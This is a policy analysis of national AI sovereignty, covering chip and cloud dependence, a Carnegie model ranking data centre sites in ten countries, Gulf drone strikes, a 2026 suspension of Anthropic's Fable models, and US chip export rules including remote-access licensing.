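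For advanced chips, most governments would have to answer yes to the first question and no to the next two. They can only make the dependence less dangerous, for instance by stockpiling chips. Training data in a national language is more promising, because a government can release its own archives within a few years and nobody abroad can do it better. Tanner and colleagues call the general approach "managed interdependence". A country accepts that it will rely on others, then uses alliances, common technical standards and a choice of suppliers to limit the harm any one of them could do.

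By this reasoning, most countries should concentrate on applications, where they have the most room to act. Governments are mostly doing something else, since many of the new projects in the CNAS index involve infrastructure and few involve data. They may be wasting money, as Tanner and colleagues warn, through duplicated and stranded investment. But even a free model needs chips to run on, so some domestic computing power is a reasonable precaution.

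CSET's framework also considers a country's motives, which it divides into national interest (security and prosperity), technological sovereignty (control over data and infrastructure) and soft power. It then looks at which layers the country builds and which it buys. According to CSET, the main motive is technological sovereignty for France and soft power for Singapore. A negotiator might infer that France would want to replace an American supplier where it could, while Singapore might keep the supplier if it could still shape the region's language models. But CSET drew on national documents and leaders' statements, which show how governments present their motives. It also assigns India all three motives, which makes India's priorities harder to infer.

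*Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) describes profiles of 12 countries and blocs across energy, compute, chips, data, models and critical minerals. The profiles assess autonomy, meaning control over AI capabilities, separately from resilience, the ability to sustain those capabilities through a shock. This distinction is useful because a country can be strong in one and weak in the other. For example, a country whose only AI data centre is state-owned has a good deal of autonomy but little resilience, because one fire could shut the centre down, while a country that rents from three foreign cloud providers is more resilient but has little autonomy.

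In the profiles, only the United States and China are fully sovereign. South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are "partially sovereign", the EU and Britain are beginning to reduce their dependence, and Israel, Singapore and Australia remain largely dependent. Singapore's place near the bottom shows that its third place in the Global AI Index does not imply sovereignty. The Netherlands ranks above the EU, which includes it, presumably because ASML's monopoly counts for more in a small country's profile than in a large bloc's. India, which has the most projects in the CNAS index, has no profile.

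These methods are better than a project count for deciding what to ask of a partner, but they rely more on judgement. Two analysts could agree on every fact about the UAE and still disagree about whether "partially sovereign" describes it.

### South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

South Korea, like India, Britain and Taiwan, is one of the few places with operational programmes in compute, models and data. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national language models, and the team led by SK Telecom released its model, A.X K1, that December. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses 33 billion of them at a time. It was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × active parameters × tokens, which gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP for A.X K1. That is less than a third of the compute used to train the first large Apertus model.

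SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on Nvidia H200s that it bought itself, starting with 1,024 and ending with 1,536. It used these American chips even though the team included Rebellions, a Korean designer of AI chips. Nvidia needs Korean memory, some of it from SK Hynix, a sister company of SK Telecom. This gives South Korea some bargaining power, although Micron's presence in the same market limits it. Other parts of South Korea's AI stack also combine foreign and domestic investment. SK Group and Amazon announced a $5.1 billion AI data centre in Ulsan, while SK Hynix plans to spend about $12.9 billion on a chip packaging plant in South Korea.

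The UAE has money and energy but makes no advanced chips. Abu Dhabi officials wanted a cloud system that would keep sensitive government data inside the emirate. Oracle runs it on Nvidia chips, the American branch of Deloitte helped set it up, and the Emirati company G42 provides the underlying infrastructure. The data may well stay in the emirate physically, but Oracle is an American company and so falls under the CLOUD Act, which can require it to hand over data stored abroad. Stargate UAE, a much larger campus, will similarly combine Emirati capital and energy with American chips, models and operators.

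The UAE has more choice at the model layer. A state research institute developed Falcon, whose weights anyone can download, and G42 helped develop Jais, which specialises in Arabic. At least one Emirati project uses Qwen, from China's Alibaba. Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, has marketed complete "sovereign" systems, with the hardware on the customer's premises, to governments including the UAE's. Mulani calls such offers, including American ones, "vendor-chaperoned sovereignty" because the customer gains capability on terms that tie it to the vendor.

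CNAS would record both Oracle and Alibaba as partners, but the UAE depends on them in different ways. If both companies cut off supply, the UAE would lose the service Oracle provides every day but could keep using the file Alibaba has already published, because Alibaba can't disable it.

| What stops | South Korea | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| New Nvidia chips | A.X K1 keeps running, but its successors suffer | Existing models keep running, but Stargate UAE stalls |
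| American cloud services | The Ulsan site is at risk, but not SK Telecom's own chips | The Abu Dhabi government could lose its AI cloud |
| American models run from abroad | Users fall back on weaker Korean models | Users fall back on Falcon, Jais or Qwen |
| New Chinese models | Little direct effect | The Qwen project keeps its present version |

By this test, the UAE's Chinese supplier is the least able to hurt it quickly. Its American suppliers could do much more harm, although they would lose a very large customer. Using both gives the UAE an alternative to raise in negotiations, but it could make Washington more cautious about what it sells. Kazakhstan has gone further towards China, and the Chinese company 01.AI directly helped build its national model.

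### Eighteen days without Fable

Governments saw how access to US AI models could be cut off on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and dismisses the evidence as minor. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*. Indian companies had gained early access only days before.

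The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30. A few days earlier, it had restored access to Mythos for about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Foreign power companies with the same need had to wait.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). In the House of Lords, a British minister spoke of building technologies "that no one else can do without" (Computer Weekly, *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*). Britain would still need foreign technology, but it could bargain for access because others would need British technology too.

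The cutoff strengthened a policy already under way. Canada had announced a plan earlier that month to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies, and the European Commission had presented its own package on technological sovereignty. In February, Tanner and colleagues had listed American export controls, tariffs and threats over Greenland among the reasons allies doubted the United States.

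Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks those fears are exaggerated. He regards the order as a hasty response to a security scare and points out that Washington could pressure its allies without ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. He seems right about the motive, but a hospital that loses a service suffers the same harm whatever the government intended, and a hasty decision is harder to prepare for than a threat. Reiners still concludes that the United States should guarantee access.

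Businesses worry less about AI sovereignty than governments do. A French researcher told Raconteur for *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European companies still put performance ahead of sovereignty. In May 2026, Thales of France and Telefónica of Spain both signed "sovereign cloud" partnerships with Google. A government that builds a domestic alternative may therefore find few companies willing to use it.

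Some motives for building sovereign AI have little to do with American reliability, and guaranteed access to Fable would not satisfy them. Singapore supports the SEA-LION models partly because existing models seemed to reflect the outlook of the American West Coast. Taiwan built its own model partly as a counterweight to Chinese ones.

### What Washington might offer

CNAS advises the United States to stop trying to get other countries to adopt its whole AI stack, a goal it calls "neither realistic nor wise". It says Washington should instead try to become the "sovereign partner of choice" by helping other governments build what they want with American technology and by making access more predictable. French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar commercial argument at the G7 summit in June, saying that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment (Japan Today's *At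 G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

American policy has moved only partly in this direction. Through the American AI Exports Program, the US government promotes packages of hardware, models and software, which other governments may see as non-negotiable. When the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain partnership, its envoy mainly asked for a guarantee of future access to chips and models. He left without one, according to Reiners, who doesn't connect the request to any comparative study. A senior State Department official has since dismissed Europe's pursuit of technological sovereignty as backward.

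CNAS's advice also serves American interests, and partners have reasons to want more than it offers. CNAS hopes they will build their capabilities with American technology rather than without it, but many want to be able to stop using it. Both sides would benefit from clear rules about when the US government can interrupt a service. They would disagree about whether an American company should help a customer move its data and models to a competitor, which is probably the best test of how sovereign such a partnership is.

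A promise also has to be believable. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance from its June workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, reports that other countries often do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner. Without trust, assurances matter less than what each side could do to the other. India has leverage through its data and huge market, and Brazil through its energy, but many states have nothing comparable. Even states with leverage may be able to use it only once, because the other side would then look for another supplier.

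### What allies could do together

Governments with layer-by-layer maps could compare them to find shared dependences. South Korea, Poland and the UAE all rely on Nvidia, so none of them could help the others if Nvidia's chips stopped coming. France bought from AMD for Adastra2, which might help in a shortage of Nvidia chips but not against a US export control, because AMD is also American. A country that wants protection from one government's decisions needs suppliers under other governments, and there are hardly any for advanced AI chips.

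A shared dependence is often a useful reason for countries to negotiate together. At the G7 summit, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models. An agreement on assured access would have to specify who qualifies, what justifies an interruption, how much notice customers get, and whether allied hospitals and power companies regain access at the same time as American ones.

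CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* mentions one possible term that would keep cloud services running for at least six months after a cutoff, ten times as long as the Fable episode lasted. But Washington probably wouldn't agree to keep a model running that long if it believed the model was dangerous, so a long notice period suits cloud services better than the newest models. For those models, a promise to treat allied users like American ones may be more realistic. The United States might ask for safety and security commitments in return, although the Stanford memo finds that many governments consider catastrophic AI risks remote.

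Allies could also use the CNAS index to avoid paying twice for the same thing. It records the languages, size and licence of each model where these are public, so a ministry planning a model for a regional language could check whether a neighbour already has one to adapt. The canton of Ticino did this within Switzerland when it adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and it got better results than with one of Meta's Llama models. Some duplication is still useful, because two small data centres in different countries are harder to disable than one large one.

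Pooling money and chips is more ambitious. Chatham House reports that Germany's plans for sovereign AI already depend on coordination with other middle powers in the EU. According to the Stanford memo, middle powers could build a "third stack" from open models and varied hardware, but only if they agree on common standards for buying and using AI. Each country would be tempted to let the others pay. Washington might also offer some of them separate deals to prevent a third stack.

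The gains from pooling chips depend on how many are pooled. Suppose three countries each had the 1,536 chips that SK Telecom ended up with. Together they could train a model with three times the compute of A.X K1 in about the same time, roughly matching the first large Apertus model. If each doubling of compute is worth about three months of progress, as the Institute for Progress's estimate of the American lead implies, tripling it is worth about five months. That would produce a better regional model, but not one that competes with Fable. The chips would also work best in one place, so two of the three governments would have to keep theirs in another country and trust it not to cut off their access.

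## The proposal for a democratic data centre coalition

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argues that the United States and other democracies should build the world's AI infrastructure together. Allies that pool their chips have to agree on where to put them, and the paper uses a model that estimates how profitable the same data centre would be in ten countries. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, though Iranian drones had hit two data centres there in March 2026, three months before the model was published.

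### One data centre in ten countries

The hypothetical data centre draws 100 MW, about a tenth as much as the largest cluster operating in March 2026. A large cloud company builds it on empty land, pays for it out of its own profits and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. The ten possible sites are in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States.

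For each country, the researchers estimate the cost of the chips and buildings, the running costs (electricity, maintenance and staff), the taxes, and the time before the first chips can run. They assume that revenue is the same everywhere. They also assume that a GB200 initially rents for $10 an hour, that the chips are in use 70% of the time, that the rent falls as newer chips come out, and that the owner replaces the chips every four years.

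The model then adds up twelve years of income minus costs, discounting future sums by about 6% a year because money that arrives later is worth less to an investor. It adds a value for the business at the end of the twelve years, equal to eight times its average annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation, and discounts that too. The total is the site's life cycle value, which is roughly $10 billion in the United States. Each country's result is the average of two cases. In one, the owner waits for a grid connection, and in the other it runs gas turbines or engines on the site until the connection is ready.

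| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |

A year's delay postpones the site's revenue, which would be nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, but it also postpones the payments for the chips. The owner therefore loses less than the $2 billion or more that the site would take in over a year. If every payment moves back a year, each is worth 1/1.06 of what it was, or 5.7% less. On $10 billion that is about $570 million, close to the model's answer. The main finding therefore depends mostly on the discount rate, and at a 3% rate, a year's delay would reduce the value by only about 3%.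 Discounting doesn't capture the advantage of having chips a year earlier, which lets a developer train better models and win customers sooner.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments should worry about speed before electricity prices. That seems right for the United States, but perhaps not for Britain, where industrial electricity costs about three times as much. In the model, the loss rises in proportion to the price, so tripling the price would cost the American site about $880 million. The ten extra months that a typical British project takes compared with an American one would cost less than $543 million. Expensive power could therefore be Britain's bigger handicap, though this calculation is rough because a data centre may not pay the usual industrial price.

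### How fast countries build

The model counts the months from when a project has its main permits and a plan for its power until its first chips run. This takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries take between two and three years.

Emirati officials can order state-owned utilities to serve an AI project first. American developers can choose a welcoming state such as Texas and use gas turbines while they wait for a grid connection. In Germany, which has one of Europe's most congested grids, a new data centre may wait up to seven years for a connection. In South Korea, an important transmission line is eight years behind schedule.

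These differences largely determine the ranking. The UAE comes first, with a site worth about 3.5% more than the American one. The United States is second, followed by Finland, Canada and India, and Germany is last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second.

The ranking near the top is not very reliable. For the United States, the researchers averaged 20 projects from Epoch AI's data and got 13 months with on-site power and 25 with grid power. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 because equipment and grid connections are getting harder to obtain and the sample probably favours fast projects. This five-month increase is sensible, but it is larger than the two-month gap between the United States and the UAE. The Emirati estimate rests largely on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE. The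 researchers have only moderate to low confidence in their timelines outside the United States.

The assumption of equal revenue could matter even more. According to the study, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%. The study also found that renting an older type of Nvidia chip costs 23% more in South Korea than elsewhere. If a Korean site could charge that much more throughout its life, its value would rise by nearly 40%, more than ten times the UAE's lead over the United States. The price difference applies to chips rented for running models, and it may not last, because new data centres could bring the price down. Even so, governments can use the model more reliably to estimate what a faster grid connection is worth than to rank close competitors.

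### From competitors to partners

In the model, the ten countries compete for the same investment, so a data centre that goes to Canada is one the United States doesn't get. The model does not calculate what they would gain by working together, so the case for a coalition depends on other evidence.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States can't build all its data centres at home. Its grid is growing slowly, and legislators in several states have proposed blocking new data centres. Some foreign customers also need computers nearby, either because their law requires it or because a service such as live translation needs fast responses. The proposed coalition would be a loose network of democracies that each contribute what they have, with no formal organisation and no need to agree on every question of AI policy.

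| Partner | What the study expects it to contribute | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | A cool climate and renewable power | 3rd |
| Canada | Hydropower, minerals and AI research | 4th |
| India | A fast-growing electricity supply | 5th |
| South Korea | Chip factories and manufacturing skill | 40 months to first operation |
| Germany | Manufacturing skill | Last |
| Japan, the Netherlands | Machines for making chips | Not included |
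| Taiwan | Advanced chip factories | Not included |

Like Chatham House's table, the model leaves out Taiwan and the Netherlands, the partners the coalition needs most, and it ranks South Korea among the slowest builders. The ranking is therefore more useful for choosing where to build data centres than for choosing members.

The study's figures for electricity have a similar weakness. The United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much as the United States alone, and well more than China. But homes and factories already use most of that power. The total also includes Germany's output, although the study ranks Germany last because new data centres there wait so long for a grid connection. Spare power at sites where a company could soon connect would be a better measure of what each ally can offer.

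The United States would get more sites, shared costs and partners that use American technology. Allies would get tax revenue, some jobs and more say over AI rules. Governments can more easily inspect and regulate a company that has billions of dollars invested in buildings on their territory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that an American data centre abroad is still largely foreign-operated and needs updates from its supplier. Anthropic switched Fable off worldwide four days after the study came out, and a data centre in Canada would not have helped Canadian users.

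The model directly supports the study's advice on building faster. Grid operators could charge for places in the queue, since industry insiders report that two-thirds of requests for power disappear when developers have to pay. Data centres could use less power at busy times. The International Energy Agency calculates that if they did so 1% of the time, the American and European grids could take on another 110 gigawatts of data centres. Governments could also put a project at the front of the queue if its owner pays for new power plants.

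The advice against tax breaks depends more on a view of how governments should spend money, since the objection is that the public would pay for them. India's planned twenty-year tax holiday could save an eligible 100 MW site more than $500 million, about as much as opening a year earlier would, so it would work by the model's measure.

The authors base their other recommendations on their political premises. They suggest giving coalition members preferential access to chips, investing jointly in minerals, researching AI safety together and agreeing on common rules for reporting incidents. They also praise Pax Silica as a first step. The model provides no evidence for or against any of this. A shared fast track for reviewing foreign investments belongs partly to both groups of recommendations, because it would save time, but only for members. The study does not report that any government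 has used its model to choose a partner.

### What the Iran war did to the ranking

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes started fires and cut the power, and water from the firefighting did further damage.

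Cloud companies normally protect customers by dividing each region into several "availability zones", so that a fire in one leaves the others running. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, more than many backup plans allowed for. Amazon later said it could not recover data stored only in one of the zones, according to a notice reproduced on StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. Six months after the strikes, more than 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored five in each place, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. The UAE, which is usually strict about keeping data in the country, let some organisations move theirs abroad.

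Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the disruption appeared local and limited. According to Știrile ProTV's Romanian report *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, analysts consulted by CNN think that wider attacks could seriously harm Gulf economies but would not paralyse global networks.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues left the war out of their main ranking but tested two scenarios. In the short-war scenario, construction takes six months longer, everything except the computing equipment costs 10% more to build, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. The Emirati site then falls from 3.5% above the American one to 1.7% below it. In the long-war scenario, with a year's delay and twice the extra costs, it is 7.8% below and in sixth place. A year's delay alone lowers it by about 5.5%, so roughly half of the long-war fall comes from insurance and construction costs.

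Even the long-war scenario may be too mild. The study cites an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose to 5% of the amount insured, five times the rate the study assumes. But that price may have been a temporary peak, and an owner might insure only part of a site.

A 1% annual risk of a data centre being destroyed would be enough to cancel the UAE's commercial advantage. According to the Wall Street Journal, AI data centres cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so a 100 MW site costs about $5 billion. At a 1% risk, the average loss would be $50 million a year, or about $420 million over twelve years at the model's discount rate. The UAE's lead of 3.5% is worth about $350 million. Nobody knows the real probability, but after March a company could hardly assume that it was well below 1%.

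Investment in the region has continued. Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish* reported that, in an April note, a Deutsche Bank Research strategist still rated Saudi Arabia and the UAE the third and fourth most attractive places for data centres, after Virginia and Texas. In October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that work continued on more than $100 billion of projects, and that Microsoft had announced over $10 billion of investment in Gulf technology by 2030. But once a company has half-built a data centre, adding defences may be cheaper than starting again elsewhere, so new commitments are a better sign of confidence. These are mixed. OpenAI, which was to be the first tenant of the UAE's planned five-gigawatt campus, had not signed a lease by September.

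The Emirati government has apparently dropped its plan to build the whole project on one campus in Abu Dhabi. Later phases will probably be spread around the country, and officials were also considering underground sites and air defences, according to six unnamed people cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42, which leads the project, said that work was going as planned. Spreading the buildings out would limit the damage from one strike, but it would also require more grid connections. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) points out that the campus at full size could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's present demand. The new design could therefore sacrifice some of the speed that put the UAE first.

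Data centres linked to the United States are still at risk. At the end of November, the head of Iran's security council threatened to attack them if American strikes resumed (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

### Which work could safely go abroad

Insurance can compensate an owner for a burnt building, but not a country whose most advanced model has been copied by a rival. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), published by Brookings in August, therefore examines which assets and workloads could go to which countries, and under what conditions. It is the first paper in a planned series, funded by Google's charitable arm, and doesn't yet rank any countries.

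The paper describes four kinds of risk. Spies or insiders could steal chips, software or a model's weights. The host country's law could force a company to hand over data or change how it operates, even if the host is a close ally. A host could use its control of the site as leverage in a dispute, because moving a data centre is slow and expensive. Someone could also attack the buildings or their power supply.

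How much each risk matters depends on what the chips are doing:

| Work done at the site | If someone steals the model | If the site stops |
|---|---|---|
| Running a freely downloadable model for local businesses | Little is lost, because the model is already public | Customers can move if they have backups elsewhere |
| Running the newest closed model for the region | A rival gets a valuable product | Customers may get slower service from another region |
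| Training an unreleased model | A rival gets it before anyone has prepared for it | The developer could lose months |
| Military planning | A rival may learn secret methods | The system could fail when the armed forces need it |

On this basis, the UAE could be a good place for the first kind of work and a poor one for the last two. The second is harder to judge. Cloud companies like to run models close to their customers, but each new region needs its own copy of the model's weights, which must then be protected. Training can take place almost anywhere, so a developer can choose a safer country without slowing responses to customers. It would give up profit worth a few percent of the site's value, which may be a reasonable price for protecting an unreleased model.

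### Choosing partners by their political system

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to lead in AI for several reasons. Authoritarian governments tend to punish people who report bad news, as Soviet officials did before the Chernobyl disaster, and a hidden failure in a powerful AI system could be just as dangerous. They could also use AI to watch their citizens and to depend less on workers and soldiers who might turn against them. A comfortable democratic lead would also reduce the pressure on developers to neglect safety. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend working with the Gulf states but keeping most of the new capacity elsewhere, partly because of these states' ties to China and partly because they produce less than a fifth as much electricity as the United States.

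These are serious arguments about who should control AI, but they apply less clearly to where data centres are located. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE, so American companies could notice and report a failure there. The Emirati government could still buy computing time for surveillance, but it could also rent that from another country.

A country's political system is also a poor guide to whether its data centres are physically safe. Before the war, Winter-Levy warned against American data centres in the Middle East, and the attacks support his argument about location. But Abu Dhabi would have been within range of the same drones under an elected government. South Korea is within range of North Korean missiles and Finland has a long border with Russia, yet both would qualify for the coalition.

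Democracy also doesn't guarantee that a partner will be reliable, as users of Fable in allied countries found out in June. Some authoritarian governments do accept conditions. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, according to Reuters. The UAE would have less reason to keep that promise if a coalition treated it as an outsider. Its money would also be hard to replace in some places. For example, France and the UAE are planning a joint data centre that will cost more than $30 billion.

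A country's political system probably matters most for legal protection. If a government wants to seize a company's chips, the company has a better chance of preventing it where courts are independent. Allies could examine the independence of a host country's courts directly, along with its foreign policy and who owns the site, instead of assuming that every democracy offers this protection.

### What allies would need to know first

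Suppose Canada wants to run a government AI system in a Finnish data centre owned by an American company. Finland ranks well in the model, but Canadian officials could not tell from its ranking whether they could rely on the site in a crisis.

They would need to read the contracts to find out who gets the remaining chips if half fail, how much notice the operator must give before ending the service, and whether the insurance covers war, which many commercial policies exclude. A consultant quoted in Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) recommends contracts that let critical systems move to an allied country within minutes. That only works if the ally has suitable idle chips and a recent copy of the data, so Canada would have to find out who is paying to keep them ready.

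Information on physical security should cover the infrastructure and suppliers a data centre depends on, as well as the building. The UAE government's head of cyber security has said that protection must extend to substations, cable routes, undersea links and every supplier with remote access, as Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) reports. The information should also include spare parts. Buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, so a drone that destroyed one could close a site for longer than the site took to build. Allies would have to exchange these details confidentially, because a list of weak points would also help an attacker.

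The legal position would be the hardest to establish, since three governments could claim some authority over the system. Finland could apply its own law to the site, the United States could give orders to the operator, and Canada would want final authority over its own data. One possible solution is a "digital embassy", an agreement that places data stored in one country under the law of another. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are exploring the idea. Such an agreement might prevent Finnish officials from reading Canadian files, but it would not stop the United States from ordering the American company to switch off its model.

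Companies hold most of this information and have little reason to publish it. Governments could offer them something in exchange for it, such as a quicker grid connection. If a year's delay really costs a developer more than $500 million, it should be willing to show its contracts and emergency plans to a group of allied governments to avoid that delay.

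## US chip export rules and the Pax Silica partnership

The United States has not set up a coalition like the one Carnegie proposes, but it already sorts its partners in two ways. Export rules determine which countries can buy American AI chips and how many. Pax Silica, a partnership the US founded in December 2025, determines which governments it works with on supply chains. The two can classify the same country in opposite ways. On November 15, 2026, Singapore signed a Pax Silica declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The next day, the US government put Singapore on a list of places from which chips were too likely to be diverted.

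### Three groups of countries

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion rule. Earlier rules had required licences mainly for chip exports to China and other countries that worried Washington. The new rule required them for exports to the whole world, but exempted some countries and rationed exports to most of the others. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts 18 exempted allies and about 120 countries subject to rationing.

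| Group | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany | No national limit |
| Middle group | Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel, Singapore, the UAE | A fixed allowance per country |
| Adversaries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Effectively none |

To count as a close ally, a country had to protect technology well and have an industry that fitted American security and foreign policy interests. The adversaries came from an existing list of countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. The middle group had no criteria of its own and contained every other country, including both Switzerland and Kenya.

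BIS set the allowance in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Each country in the middle group could import up to 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double that by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders below about 1,700 H100s did not count toward the allowance, and data-centre companies that passed a security review could import more.

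BIS could have enforced these limits by adding up new exports, without knowing how many chips a country already had. But a uniform allowance was crude, because it gave India one H100 for every 29,000 people and Malta one for every 11. At the power use that CoreWeave's figures imply, 50,000 H100s need about 74 MW, so a country's basic three-year allowance would not have filled the single 100 MW data centre in Carnegie's model.

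The grouping also split the European Union, with 10 of its 27 members among the close allies and the other 17 under limits. On the day the rule came out, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The split also made little practical sense inside a single market, since a Polish company could rent chips in Germany.

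Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. That week the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) recounts. BIS now argued that the rule's country groups would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The limits were never enforced, so nobody can tell whether they would have kept chips from China, as their designers hoped, or pushed the middle group of countries to Chinese suppliers, as opponents feared.

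### Deals with individual countries

The older rules applied for the next 18 months. They required licences for chips going to about 40 countries, and for chips going to companies headquartered in China and certain other states, anywhere in the world, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The administration then made separate arrangements with the countries that mattered most to it.

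The UAE signed an AI cooperation framework with Washington in May 2025, and in July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved it into one of the most trusted country groups. The Emirati government and certain companies could then receive AI chips without a licence. *News and Updates* (2026), where BIS announced the change, credits the UAE with a commitment to preventing diversion. It also credits the UAE with supporting the American campaign against Iran and notes its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in the United States, but unlike the commitment on diversion, neither is evidence about where the chips will end up.

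The US has also loosened its chip export rules for China. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as an H100 but has more memory. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has considered applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of normally refusing them. The exporter has to show that the sale won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the product. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. The bureau says the applicant must also list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

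*BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post by the data-centre company Introl, reports two further conditions, a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume. Under the cap, China can receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do. If Nvidia sold 400,000 H200s in the US, it could sell 200,000 to China, four times the basic allowance that the Diffusion rule gave Poland.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". CNAS (2026) objects that chips are scarce, so each one sold to China leaves one fewer for American companies and allies. The condition about manufacturing capacity only partly addresses this objection, because it covers American customers but not allies waiting for the same chips.

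The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, promotes chip exports rather than restricting them. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, name their target countries, and can seek government loans or guarantees. The packages still have to comply with export controls, so one part of the Commerce Department may promote a sale that another part has to license.

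### Renting chips in a third country

Chinese companies could rent access abroad to AI chips that US export rules barred them from buying. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as Washington tightened its rules on sales to China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not make clear whether that included a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company used over the internet. Such rentals may have become China's largest source of compute.

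The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap in two steps. In May 2026, it confirmed that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. In November, it issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides a significant volume of compute to companies from China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

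"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones. At 16,000 TPP per H100, that is 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. Under the assumptions used earlier for treaty limits, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. This is roughly the compute used to train South Korea's A.X K1, and less than a quarter of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A Chinese developer can therefore still train a modest model abroad without special permission. It might also be able to rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would work well for running a finished model, though poorly for training one large model.

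If a data centre in Norway rents 500 H100s to a Chinese developer, neither the data centre nor its supplier needs a licence. If the developer later asks for 1,000, the data centre's owner has to apply to Washington for one, even if the chips have been in the building for a year. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before it ships anything. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

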